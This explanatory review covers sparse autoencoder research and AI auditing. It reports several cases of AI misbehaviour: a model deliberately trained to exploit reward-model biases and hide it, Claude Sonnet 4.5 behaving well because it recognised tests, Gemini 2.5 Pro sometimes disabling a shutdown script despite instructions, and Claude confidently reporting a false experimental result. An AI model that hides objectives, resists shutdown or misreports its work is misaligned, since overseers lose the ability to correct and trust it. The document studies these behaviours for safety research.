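| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

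SHIFT used layer 4, where the baseline of deleting words did slightly worse. The baseline matched SHIFT only when the probe was moved to layer 1. Anyone can move the probe, but someone with only biased data couldn't directly tell that layer 1 is better.

Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He still thinks the idea is sound because SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples that separate gender from profession. A reply to the post adds that SHIFT can expose a bias nobody has noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing the bias already. In safety work, the bias might be a reward model's preference for flattery, which deleting a list of words would not remove. The post's author knew of no study that had tried SHIFT on that kind of problem.

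### The hidden-objective game

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

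SAEs helped investigators in this game, but Marks acknowledges that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good baseline. Investigators could use it to search the training data for documents that explained the behaviour.

Later experiments used AI agents as investigators. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues review these experiments in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They report that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the misbehaving model's own data, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. They worry that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

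### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tested an alternative called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and reconstructs it, but the compressed version is a passage of English. One language model, the verbalizer, reads the activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error.

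That objective doesn't require readable text, and in early runs the verbalizer sometimes produced gibberish that still improved reconstruction. So the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text preceding each activation. After that, they found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction.

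For the auditing game, they trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the Oxford documents. They gave agents different combinations of tools and counted a run as a win if the agent's report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

| Access to training data | Did the SAE help? | Did the NLA help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes |
| All training data | no | yes |
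| Only the data with the Oxford documents | no | no, search alone did well |

The SAE had latents for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the idea of exploiting reward models. The NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned that idea directly. Agents found the Oxford documents almost immediately when they could search only the first stage of training data, but they did worse when they could search every stage because they mostly searched the later ones.

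The comparison favoured the NLA in some ways. It started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. A real auditor could also start from a copy, so this is a legitimate advantage. The choice of layer is a bigger problem. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs at a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, and a real auditor wouldn't know which layer to pick. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after checking the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand.

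NLAs also make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Over training, reconstruction improved and the descriptions did better on five tests of how much information they contained, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse. Reconstruction error is therefore only a partial guide to the quality of an NLA, just as it is for an SAE. The researchers advise trusting general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across several tokens.

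### SAEs in Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic used both tools when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool.

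Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to an output. A latent for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. In this case, the SAE helped confirm a hypothesis that came from the NLA.

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs showed Claude Opus 4.8 apparently reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Outside Anthropic, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after it was trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered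 the word for most of the models tested.

### Matching formal mathematics

In October 2026, Yang, Meng and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* that SAEs beat dense activations at a task with a clear right answer. The task was to take a math problem stated in Lean 4, a language for writing formal proofs, and find the same problem in another such language, such as Isabelle, HOL Light or Metamath.

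They run each statement through a language model, encode its activations with an SAE, and average the latent activations over the statement. Then they multiply each latent by a weight that depends on how rare it is:

weight = log(N / (1 + n)), or zero if this is negative

N is the number of statements and n is the number on which the latent fires. With 500 statements, a latent that fires on four has a weight of log 100, or about 4.6, while one that fires on all of them has a weight of zero. Search engines have long used the same kind of weighting to count rare words more than words like "the". The method then ranks candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted latents.

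The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if the right statement comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows the results with Gemma-2-9B.

| Target language | Matching by shared text | Dense activations | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

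The largest gain over dense activations, 0.45 on Metamath, looks less impressive given that simply comparing the text yields 0.615. The gain on HOL Light is substantial whether the baseline is dense activations or text comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted SAE also beat dense activations on all three languages, though by less.

Without weighting, SAEs did worse than dense activations. One latent, described as "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of tokens in ordinary text, so it made almost any two statements look similar. The weighting removed this latent's influence without changing the SAE. The learned directions also mattered. When Yang and colleagues applied the same weighting to random directions, the results were worse than with dense activations on every task.

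The strongest baseline, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was trained specifically for search and scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the formal mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest it may have memorized the problems, which have been public for years, but they acknowledge that their own model may have seen them too. The SAE method's advantage is that it needs no matched pairs for training, but it was tested only on searches where the right answer was among the candidates.

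### What a failure counts against

Nanda has described three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He thinks the first is still promising and that DeepMind's harmful-intent test was evidence against the other two. Marks thinks it instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. This idea could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly, so he thinks the result counts against interpretability in general.

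Marks is right that a sparse probe's poor performance is weak evidence about SAEs, because a sparse probe can miss a concept spread over many features, however good the SAE is. But a perfect SAE would reconstruct activations exactly, so a dense probe would work equally well on the reconstructions. In DeepMind's test, the dense probe did noticeably worse on reconstructions than on the original activations when the prompts were unfamiliar, which is evidence against the SAEs DeepMind used.

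Nanda replies that failing at such an important task counts against SAEs whatever the reason. This is convincing as practical advice but weaker as evidence that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts. He also says the gap could mean either that the SAEs were bad or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, and only the first would be a fault in the SAEs.

Similarly, a latent could be useless for steering even if it represents something the model uses. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's output scores changed. The changes rarely all pointed in the same direction. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text will favour a different word each time.

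When another method beats an SAE, Marks suggests asking whether that method involves interpreting the model. If it doesn't, then interpretability is less necessary than people thought. He counts linear probes among these non-interpretability methods when they serve only as classifiers. If the better method also interprets the model, the result counts mainly against SAEs.

By this standard, the auditing game supports both sides. Neither tool helped when agents could search the right documents, so interpretability was unnecessary there. When agents had no training data, the NLA helped and the SAE didn't, so that failure was specific to SAEs. This evidence comes from one misbehaving model and one SAE, but it shows that SAE failures don't always carry over to other interpretability methods.

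Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would have a person choose which latents a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to choose the latents, and got only small gains. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when no available data can isolate the behaviour of interest. For example, a model that says what it believes and one that says what the user believes will give the same answers whenever model and user agree. One respondent questioned whether this would be a problem in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data.

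### Unknown concepts and clustering

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a different explanation of the mixed results, which is that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. The user supplies the concept in probing, steering and unlearning, whereas hypothesis generation has to find it. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a publisher knows what surprise is but might not know that it makes people click.

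This fits most of the failures and the success of HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers developed. It fits the auditing game less well, because the agents were looking for an objective nobody had told them about and the SAE still didn't help. An SAE can reveal a concept only if it has a latent for that concept, and this one apparently had no clear latent for exploiting reward models. Dataset debugging is also a search for unknowns, but ordinary probes could do it. The formal-mathematics study fits neither category neatly, because nobody names a concept and the result is a match between two statements.

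A commenter on DeepMind's announcement argues that SAEs belong with clustering and other methods that look for patterns in unlabelled data. Clusters can be useful for a first look at a dataset even if they aren't the only correct way to divide it. They may also have odd gaps and boundaries, and a supervised method will usually do better once the researcher knows what to look for. Marks largely agrees and says he already treated SAEs as "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms.

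On this view, it is less of a problem that two training runs produce different latents, since two clusterings of the same data can both be informative. The more important question is whether SAEs are better than other ways of exploring data. HypotheSAEs found about twice as many significant hypotheses as BERTopic. BERTopic assigns each text to a single topic, while an SAE can describe a text with several latents. But the commenter thinks it is still unclear whether SAEs explain a model's behaviour better than methods that look only at its inputs and outputs, which don't require access to its activations or training an SAE.

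## How the scores influenced what researchers worked on

SAEs look most promising for finding concepts that nobody has named, but success at that is hard to score. Reconstruction error and L0 take minutes to compute, and researchers used them to compare most of the new SAE designs of 2024. Some of those researchers now say that competing on these scores slowed them down. Their testimony is the main evidence that the scores influenced what the field worked on. It better explains which SAE projects people chose than why so many people worked on SAEs.

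### The research loop

In 2024, a researcher trying to improve SAEs would change the activation function, the loss or the network structure, train SAEs at several sparsity levels, and plot reconstruction error against L0. If the new curve was lower than the best existing one, the researcher published the design, and others built on it or tried to beat it. Karvonen and colleagues list ten designs from that year, including Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, and say that most of them came from attempts to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

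One attraction of the basic measures was that they were quick and easy to run. In SAEBench, they take about 9 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card and need no set-up. RAVEL, which tests whether latents can be used to change one fact without disturbing others, takes 45 minutes per SAE after a one-time set-up of 45 minutes. Comparing seven designs at six sparsity levels involves 42 SAEs, so the basic measures would take just over six hours and RAVEL about 32. Before SAEBench came out in March 2025, a researcher would often have had to build the other tests first.

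Reconstruction error also showed differences between designs, which other scores often failed to do. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's interpretability team found in August 2024 that most SAE variants scored about the same on automated interpretability, though better than the original ReLU design. Papers on new designs tended to report interpretability results that were inconclusive or secondary. Researchers with a new design could therefore show a clear improvement on reconstruction but often on nothing else, and a clear improvement is easier to publish than a tie on a more relevant measure.

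Nobody knew how low the error had to be, so researchers had no point at which to stop and could count any reduction as progress.

### A weak measure or a spoiled one

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Suppose there are two ways to lower an SAE's reconstruction error at a given L0. Fixing shrinkage lowers it by 3 points and makes the latents more useful, while letting specific latents absorb general ones lowers it by another 3 points but makes the latents less useful. A researcher who looks only at the error will do both. A lower error then indicates a better SAE only until improvements like the first run out, after which lowering it further makes the SAE worse.

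A measure can also be weak from the start, so that a better score is little evidence of usefulness at any stage. Optimising for it wastes effort but doesn't make SAEs worse. To tell whether reconstruction error was always a weak measure or became one through optimisation, researchers have to compare older and newer designs on some other test. The newer designs should do worse on that test if optimisation spoiled the measure, and about as well or slightly better if it was always weak.

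The results mostly fit the view that reconstruction is a weak measure. In SAEBench, all six newer designs beat the original ReLU SAE on absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that remove latents from a classifier. Chanin's later audit cast doubt on the two classifier tests, but even without them, there is no sign of a general decline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probing performance rose very slightly across eight designs. Among the newer designs, reconstruction is a poor guide to absorption. For instance, Gated SAEs recover more of the language model's loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing, but consistently do worse on absorption.

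The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues supports the same interpretation. Explained variance was a poor indicator of how many true features an SAE had recovered, even though nobody had chosen SAE designs based on their performance on that data.

One sign of real harm is that TopK SAEs reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs but agree less between training runs. Another is absorption, in which optimisation makes latents worse. But absorption happens within a single training run and also affects ReLU SAEs, so competition between designs didn't create it.

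### Did the scores steer the field?

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its December 2025 post, says the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed much faster by measuring success on tasks instead of on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Nanda recalls that his team had "some pretty mediocre metrics" but at least had a number it could try to improve. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was deprioritising SAE research and advised others to do much less of it.

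Karvonen and colleagues claim more broadly that the trade-off "dominated" recent SAE development. They say many researchers fell back on it, despite its known limitations, because each existing test covered only one aspect of SAE quality.

Nobody seems to have counted SAE papers by how they evaluated their results, so the claim that scores influenced what researchers worked on rests on these researchers' accounts. The accounts deserve some weight because the researchers built several of the designs and are criticising their own work. But they are judging with hindsight, and the three sources aren't independent, since Nanda co-wrote SAEBench and both of the DeepMind posts.

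Researchers may also have focused on reconstruction because they could measure reconstruction error for any model and any layer. Shu and colleagues call evaluating SAEs inherently challenging because there are no ground-truth labels, and the better tests devised in 2024 worked only where researchers could get around this. One test compared SAEs with dictionaries built using labels, but it required detailed knowledge of how GPT-2 small performs one particular task. Another used models that play board games, where the important concepts are known, but its scores can't be applied to language models.

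Researchers also knew about the problem early. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off. They added four other measures:

- how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction
- whether single latents match labelled concepts
- whether simple token patterns explain when a latent fires
- whether removing a latent affects only a few of the model's outputs

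These measures could conflict. Raising L0 made the token-pattern explanations worse but improved the results on labelled concepts and on removing latents. Researchers who wanted to look beyond reconstruction therefore had to decide which other measures mattered, and they had no agreed way to do so.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" warned early on that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features, which makes it implausible that researchers simply mistook one for the other. They may still not have heeded the warning. The paper also recommended TopK partly because it gave a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and several later designs competed with TopK on that trade-off.

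The scores also don't explain well why people started working on SAEs. Google DeepMind's team took them up because they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation, which would make much of interpretability easier. Smith and colleagues gave a similar justification for the field's large investment. That hope was a reason to work on SAEs whatever their scores. A commenter on the December 2025 post, a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, instead blames the community's deference to a few admired researchers.

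The people who built and promoted SAEs also ran many of the tests that exposed their weaknesses. Senthooran Rajamanoharan was first author of the papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. He and Nanda then worked with Kantamneni and colleagues on the study in which SAE probes failed to beat simpler classifiers. Kantamneni and Engels say they "really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers who cared only about scores probably wouldn't have run these studies. Still, about a year and a half passed between the first SAE papers on language models and DeepMind's change of course.

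The testimony supports the claim that easily computed scores influenced which improvements to SAEs were tried by at least one leading team, and probably by many others. There is little evidence that the scores caused the investment in SAEs as a whole.

Some later work on SAE designs reports practical tests even when the results show no benefit. Deshpande, for example, used 113 labelled tasks to test the design that preserves linear readouts, and reported that it didn't improve probes with few latents. Under the old practice, a researcher could have left this test out, though one paper isn't enough to show that the field's habits have changed.

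### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described *pragmatic interpretability*, the approach it had adopted after turning away from SAE research. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judges its work by progress on them.

Each project has a *North Star*, a goal that would be a meaningful step towards safety, and a *proxy task*, which researchers can test on today's models to see whether they are getting closer. A proxy task is very similar to a downstream task, though the name is easy to confuse with a proxy metric such as reconstruction error. The team chose the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task isn't the real goal. They consider a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had moved closer to the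 North Star.

| Reason for the work | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model |
| Catch an AI that is scheming | Identify hidden goals in powerful systems | Train a model to have a known goal and see whether investigators can find it |
| Control what fine-tuning teaches a model | Control fine-tuning when a misleading cue can't be removed | Stop a model learning a cue that is in every training example, without changing the data |

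The team's main example is the pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the model ran made it less aware of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

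SAEs did no better at this than the direction from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind's team says it would have predicted the opposite when it was working on SAEs, because they were supposed to provide cleaner directions for abstract concepts. However, if the subtracted direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, removing it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

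Such cases led the team to recommend trying the simplest methods first, an approach it calls *method minimalism*. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

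Under this approach, lower reconstruction error is no longer a goal in itself, because the team sees no clear larger goal that it serves. The team still supports SAE research with a practical aim, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. It also wants researchers who explore freely to finish with a test that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. For example, a steering direction that changes how often a model attempts blackmail is stronger evidence than a latent whose description mentions evaluation awareness.

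### Over-optimising a proxy task

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

The team's main safeguard is to keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to advance the goal, for example by testing on a different kind of data. If the task no longer serves the goal, the team recommends changing or replacing it. The team has applied this check to the auditing game in which investigators look for a model's hidden objective, and it doubts that solutions that amounted to searching the training documents would work on a real case.

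In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work, Lindsey's team took the further precaution of not searching for the direction that produced the most misaligned behaviour, since that direction might simply have made the model behave badly. The researchers could optimise how well a direction suppressed awareness of being tested, but they had to keep the rate of misaligned behaviour as an independent result. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

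These safeguards depend on someone noticing that a task no longer measures progress toward its goal, and the strategy gives no general method for that. Nobody can directly measure the gap between a proxy task and the North Star, because the North Star concerns future models. Proxy tasks still have an advantage over reconstruction error, because an SAE can lose to a simpler method on them. DeepMind's team learned more from that kind of failure than from months of improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

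One commenter objected that the strategy of choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team concedes that free exploration may produce the most important insights and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team expects too many researchers to choose exploration anyway, because they enjoy it.

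### Leo Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who led the 2024 work on TopK SAEs, defended the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares this to using a proper debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from the output. Such understanding could help researchers decide between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He also expects it to carry over better to future models that look very different from today's.

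Gao thinks ambitious research does have good measures. One he favours starts with an explanation of when each feature activates. Researchers use the explanations to simulate the activations, substitute them for the real ones in the model, and check whether the model still works as well. This is much stricter than an automated interpretability score, because the explanations together have to preserve the model's performance. Another measure tests whether a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components that supposedly explains a behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour.

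Gao says the strictest measures researchers can think of currently give every method a score of exactly zero, so they have to start with weaker ones and gradually tighten them. Researchers have little incentive to adopt a stricter measure, because their results will look no more impressive than earlier ones. He proposes that the field value rigour more. The same incentive problem would have discouraged SAE researchers from replacing reconstruction with a harder test on which their designs might tie or lose.

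As evidence of progress, Gao cites his team's work on models trained to have few connections. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons in total. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier circuit came from an existing model.

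In reply, one commenter argued that full understanding is unattainable because a capable AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. If the goal is only to answer particular questions better, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods work only for a limited time. Once developers use a signal from inside a model to correct it, training may teach the model to hide that signal. This commenter thought a deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem.

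### Training an assistant to interpret models

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a third option, training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. Researchers first choose a task that requires knowing something about a model's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of changing an activation. They then train the assistant on a large amount of data for that task and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

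In the post's example, the assistant predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. An encoder reduces each activation to a few active concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions using only those concepts. This resembles an SAE, but it is trained to answer questions rather than to reconstruct the activation. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition.

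Training an assistant directly on a chosen task gives researchers a measurable goal and can make use of more data and computing power, but it also puts much more optimisation pressure on that task. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show how this can go wrong, because their output kept including false claims even as their reconstructions improved. The post suggests also rewarding an assistant for how well people perform with its help, possibly using a language model in place of the people. That would be closer to the real goal, but the language model would be another proxy.

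### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its new strategy, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools but hoped they would still be useful to others.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. It has SAEs for every layer of all ten models, and some of these SAEs have up to a million latents. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total.

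The SAEs use the JumpReLU design, plus a penalty on latents that fire very often and a version of the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption. In earlier experiments, both additions had made reconstruction slightly worse at a given L0, but the team used them anyway to fix known faults. In March, it had advised other researchers to do the same.

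## AI agents that optimise sparse autoencoder benchmarks

AI agents can now do overnight the kind of work that Google DeepMind's team spent months on in 2024, when it tried to improve its SAEs' scores. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a 2026 experiment in which Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 redesign SAEs to score higher on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with known features that he also used to audit SAEBench. Claude raised the score a great deal, but nobody has shown that its design works better on a real language model.

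### The overnight run

SynthSAEBench suits an agent because training an SAE on it takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Its F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction is closest to the latent's own. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires.

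F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature occurs 100 times and its latent fires 90 times, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.89, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.84. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reported that the best SAE they tested, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of 0.88, while supervised logistic regression probes reached 0.97. Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last on the same data, but they used a different measure.

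Chanin wrote a file called TASK.md with instructions for Claude to improve the SAE's scores and a list of ideas to try. He also asked Claude to look at related fields before starting. A simple loop then repeatedly prompted Claude to follow the instructions in the file. On each pass, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas while the loop was running.

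By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, the same as the probes' score. The average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin got only about 0.87 when he trained a decoder of the same width on the true feature activations, so an SAE this narrow may not be able to score much higher.

Chanin lists five changes that helped:

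| Change | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lower k gradually | More latents can fire early in training | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Block some gradients between Matryoshka groups | Errors of the middle-sized groups no longer alter the latents in smaller ones | An option in the code that Chanin hinted at |
| Refine the encoder's output | The SAE corrects its first choice of latents | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
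| Tilt the loss | Badly reconstructed activations count for more | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort latents by frequency | Common latents move into the first Matryoshka groups | Chanin |

Three of the five therefore came from Chanin's code or suggestions. He credits the new encoder with a few percentage points and calls the tilted loss very minor. But he doesn't give a figure for each change, so it's unclear how much of the gain Claude would have found without him.

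He also had to check Claude's conclusions. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from ever testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes until he pushed it to try something different.

### An encoder from 2010

A standard encoder calculates each latent's output separately, so a latent can fire when its own feature is absent, because its direction overlaps with that of a feature that is present. Classical methods for finding sparse codes avoid this by repeatedly comparing the reconstruction with the input and correcting the code. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun trained a network called LISTA to approximate this process. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), LISTA needs 10 to 20 steps to reach a result that takes a classical method more than 100. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation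 Learning* (2026) explains that a standard SAE corresponds to LISTA with a single step.

Claude added one correction to the usual encoder. The SAE encodes the activation, subtracts its reconstruction from the activation, and passes the remaining error through the encoder again. It adds 0.3 times the result to the encoder's first outputs and then chooses the active latents again.

Suppose an SAE can use two latents per token. Latents A, B and C have the decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the encoder uses the same directions. Feature A is present at strength 2, feature B is present at strength 1, and feature C is absent, so the activation is (2, 0, 1).

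| Latent | First output | Chosen at first | Encoder output for the error | Corrected output | Chosen after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | yes | −0.72 | 1.78 | yes |
| B | 1.0 | no | 1.0 | 1.30 | yes |
| C | 1.2 | yes | −1.2 | 0.84 | no |

C fires at first only because it overlaps with A. The correction lowers C's output, raises B's, and leads to the right choice.

With more than three correction steps, or with a learned step size instead of 0.3, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next. These SAEs had the best explained variance but poor F1, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between features. An agent told to maximise explained variance would probably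 have kept adding steps.

### Bussmann's leave-one-out refinement

Bart Bussmann, who led the work on Matryoshka SAEs, replied to Chanin's post, saying he had done the same thing two weeks earlier. His group of Claude agents found a different solution and reached an F1 of 0.989.

Their method, leave-one-out refinement, checks whether the reconstruction needs each active latent. If r is the reconstruction error, d the latent's direction and c its activation, the latent's score is

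r·d + c‖d‖²

This score measures how much of the activation would remain unexplained along d if the latent were switched off. The method sets a latent to zero if its score is below a threshold. In the example above, the error after the first encoding is (−0.72, −0.96, 1). Latent A scores −0.72 + 2.0 = 1.28, while C scores −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so any threshold between the two scores removes only C. The method can't recover B, because it only switches latents off.

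In Bussmann's experiment, it removed roughly a third of the active latents. It works on an already trained SAE, so testing it on language models should take fairly little compute, but he hadn't done so.

The 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.97, so the probes don't set an upper limit. A linear probe scores each feature on its own, whereas the refinement takes into account which other latents are active.

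### The best of 100 equal variants

An agent that tries many designs will find some that score well by luck. Suppose 100 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The best one will score about 2.51s above the true value on average. With ten variants the figure is 1.54s, and with 1,000 it is 3.24s. Here is what this would mean for some of the SAEBench tests, using the means and standard deviations from Chanin's audit:

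| Test | True score | Standard deviation | Expected best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.805 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.849 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.745 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.194 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.147 |

On TPP, the winner would appear 56% better than the others despite being no better. These figures exclude variation between training runs, which would increase this false advantage.

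An ordinary significance test doesn't help if it ignores the other 99 attempts. Even if s were known exactly, the best of 100 variants that are no better or worse than the baseline would beat a single baseline run by a significant margin (2.77s at the 95% level) about 40% of the time.

One commenter on Chanin's post suspects that many reported gains from automated research are noise of this kind. The commenter co-wrote *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to search for probes that better detect cyberattack requests. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and build on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers think a large early improvement on the validation data came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to score better.

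The search still improved the probe. Error on separate test data fell from 3.53% for the starting probe to 2.53% for the final design, a smaller gain than the validation scores had suggested.

Chanin agrees that much automated research will probably select changes that scored higher by chance, and that his own run probably did too. But luck is unlikely to explain most of Claude's gain of 0.09. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds, the spread in scores was too small to see on their plots for most SAEs. Even if the standard deviation were 0.005, the best of 100 equally good variants would gain only 0.013 by chance.

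A more likely problem is over-fitting to the benchmark. SynthSAEBench's standard data come from one synthetic model, which fixes how often features occur and how they are related. Claude could have found a design that suits those settings. Its advantage would then hold on new samples from that model but might disappear on other models. Chanin suspects this explains part of the success, and planned to test the design on a range of synthetic models. A commenter suggested having a second Claude look for settings that make the new design fail.

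### Later evidence from language models

Chanin warned readers not to assume that the improvements would carry over to language models. His own checks with SAEBench were inconclusive. The new encoder seemed to break on language models at a correction strength of 0.3, and at lower strengths he couldn't tell its effect from noise. He estimates that testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing power, because it requires several seeds and several levels of L0.

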